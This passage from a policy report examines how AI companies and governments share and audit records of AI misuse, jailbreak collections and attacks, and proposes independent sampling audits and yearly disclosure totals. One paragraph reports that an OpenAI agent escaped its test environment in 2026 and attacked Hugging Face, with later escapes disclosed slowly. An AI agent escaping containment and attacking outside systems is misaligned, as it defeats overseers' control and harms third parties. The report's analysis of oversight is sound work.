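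The agreement uses "threats" narrowly, to mean attempts to gain access to AI models or manipulate them, so a fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods, and that the Forum has used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets. It gives no numbers, and the Forum plans to share some of the results only privately because they are too sensitive to publish.

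Companies also pass on information outside the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they send technical traces of attacks to partners, and Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* describes American companies sharing information to identify who is copying their models. This sharing helps companies catch attackers, but it doesn't let outsiders check a company's claims.

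Even if companies pooled their records, they would have to relabel many of them. OpenAI's 2025 report sorts cyber activity into categories such as "LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting", while Anthropic uses ATT&CK. A shared table with a few fields, such as attack stage, outcome and source of the first lead, would make the records comparable and make it possible to correct for shared leads.

#### What outside analysts can do

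Verizon could check Anthropic's interpretation of the banned accounts more easily than it could check the data, because Anthropic had already chosen the accounts and labelled the techniques.

A stronger check would let an auditor draw a random sample from everything a company flagged, including cases it dropped, and label the sample independently. The auditor could publish how often the labels agreed and how many real cases the company had left out, without revealing any prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also call for researchers and companies' security teams to work more closely together, and they think independent security analysts will matter more if attackers move to open-weight models.

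Escapes by AI agents suggest that voluntary disclosure by companies is incomplete. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some came to light only because independent researchers discovered them. These incidents aren't misuse, because the agents acted without human authorisation.

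#### What governments require or encourage

Companies give governments some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google's promise that it will "aim to share" information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Google decides when that condition applies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws. These are flaws that attackers might exploit, so the group's records don't show who has misused AI or how.

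In the United States, the legal basis for sharing information about attacks is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of an attack with each other and the government, and protects them from some lawsuits when they do. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the act expires on December 11, 2026. In November, President Trump's AI task force discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but it announced no new rule.

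Mandatory reporting would produce a different kind of record from a company's misuse corpus because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, reporting laws apply only to events above a set level of severity. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs. As an industry body, it has an interest in keeping mandatory reports few, but it is right that an overly broad rule could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Still, a severity threshold would leave out most failed attempts and refused requests, so a regulator with only these reports would know about the worst incidents but very little about how often people attempt misuse. Requiring companies to publish yearly totals of all the attempts they detected, and any changes in their detection methods, would fill part of that gap without a separate report for each case.
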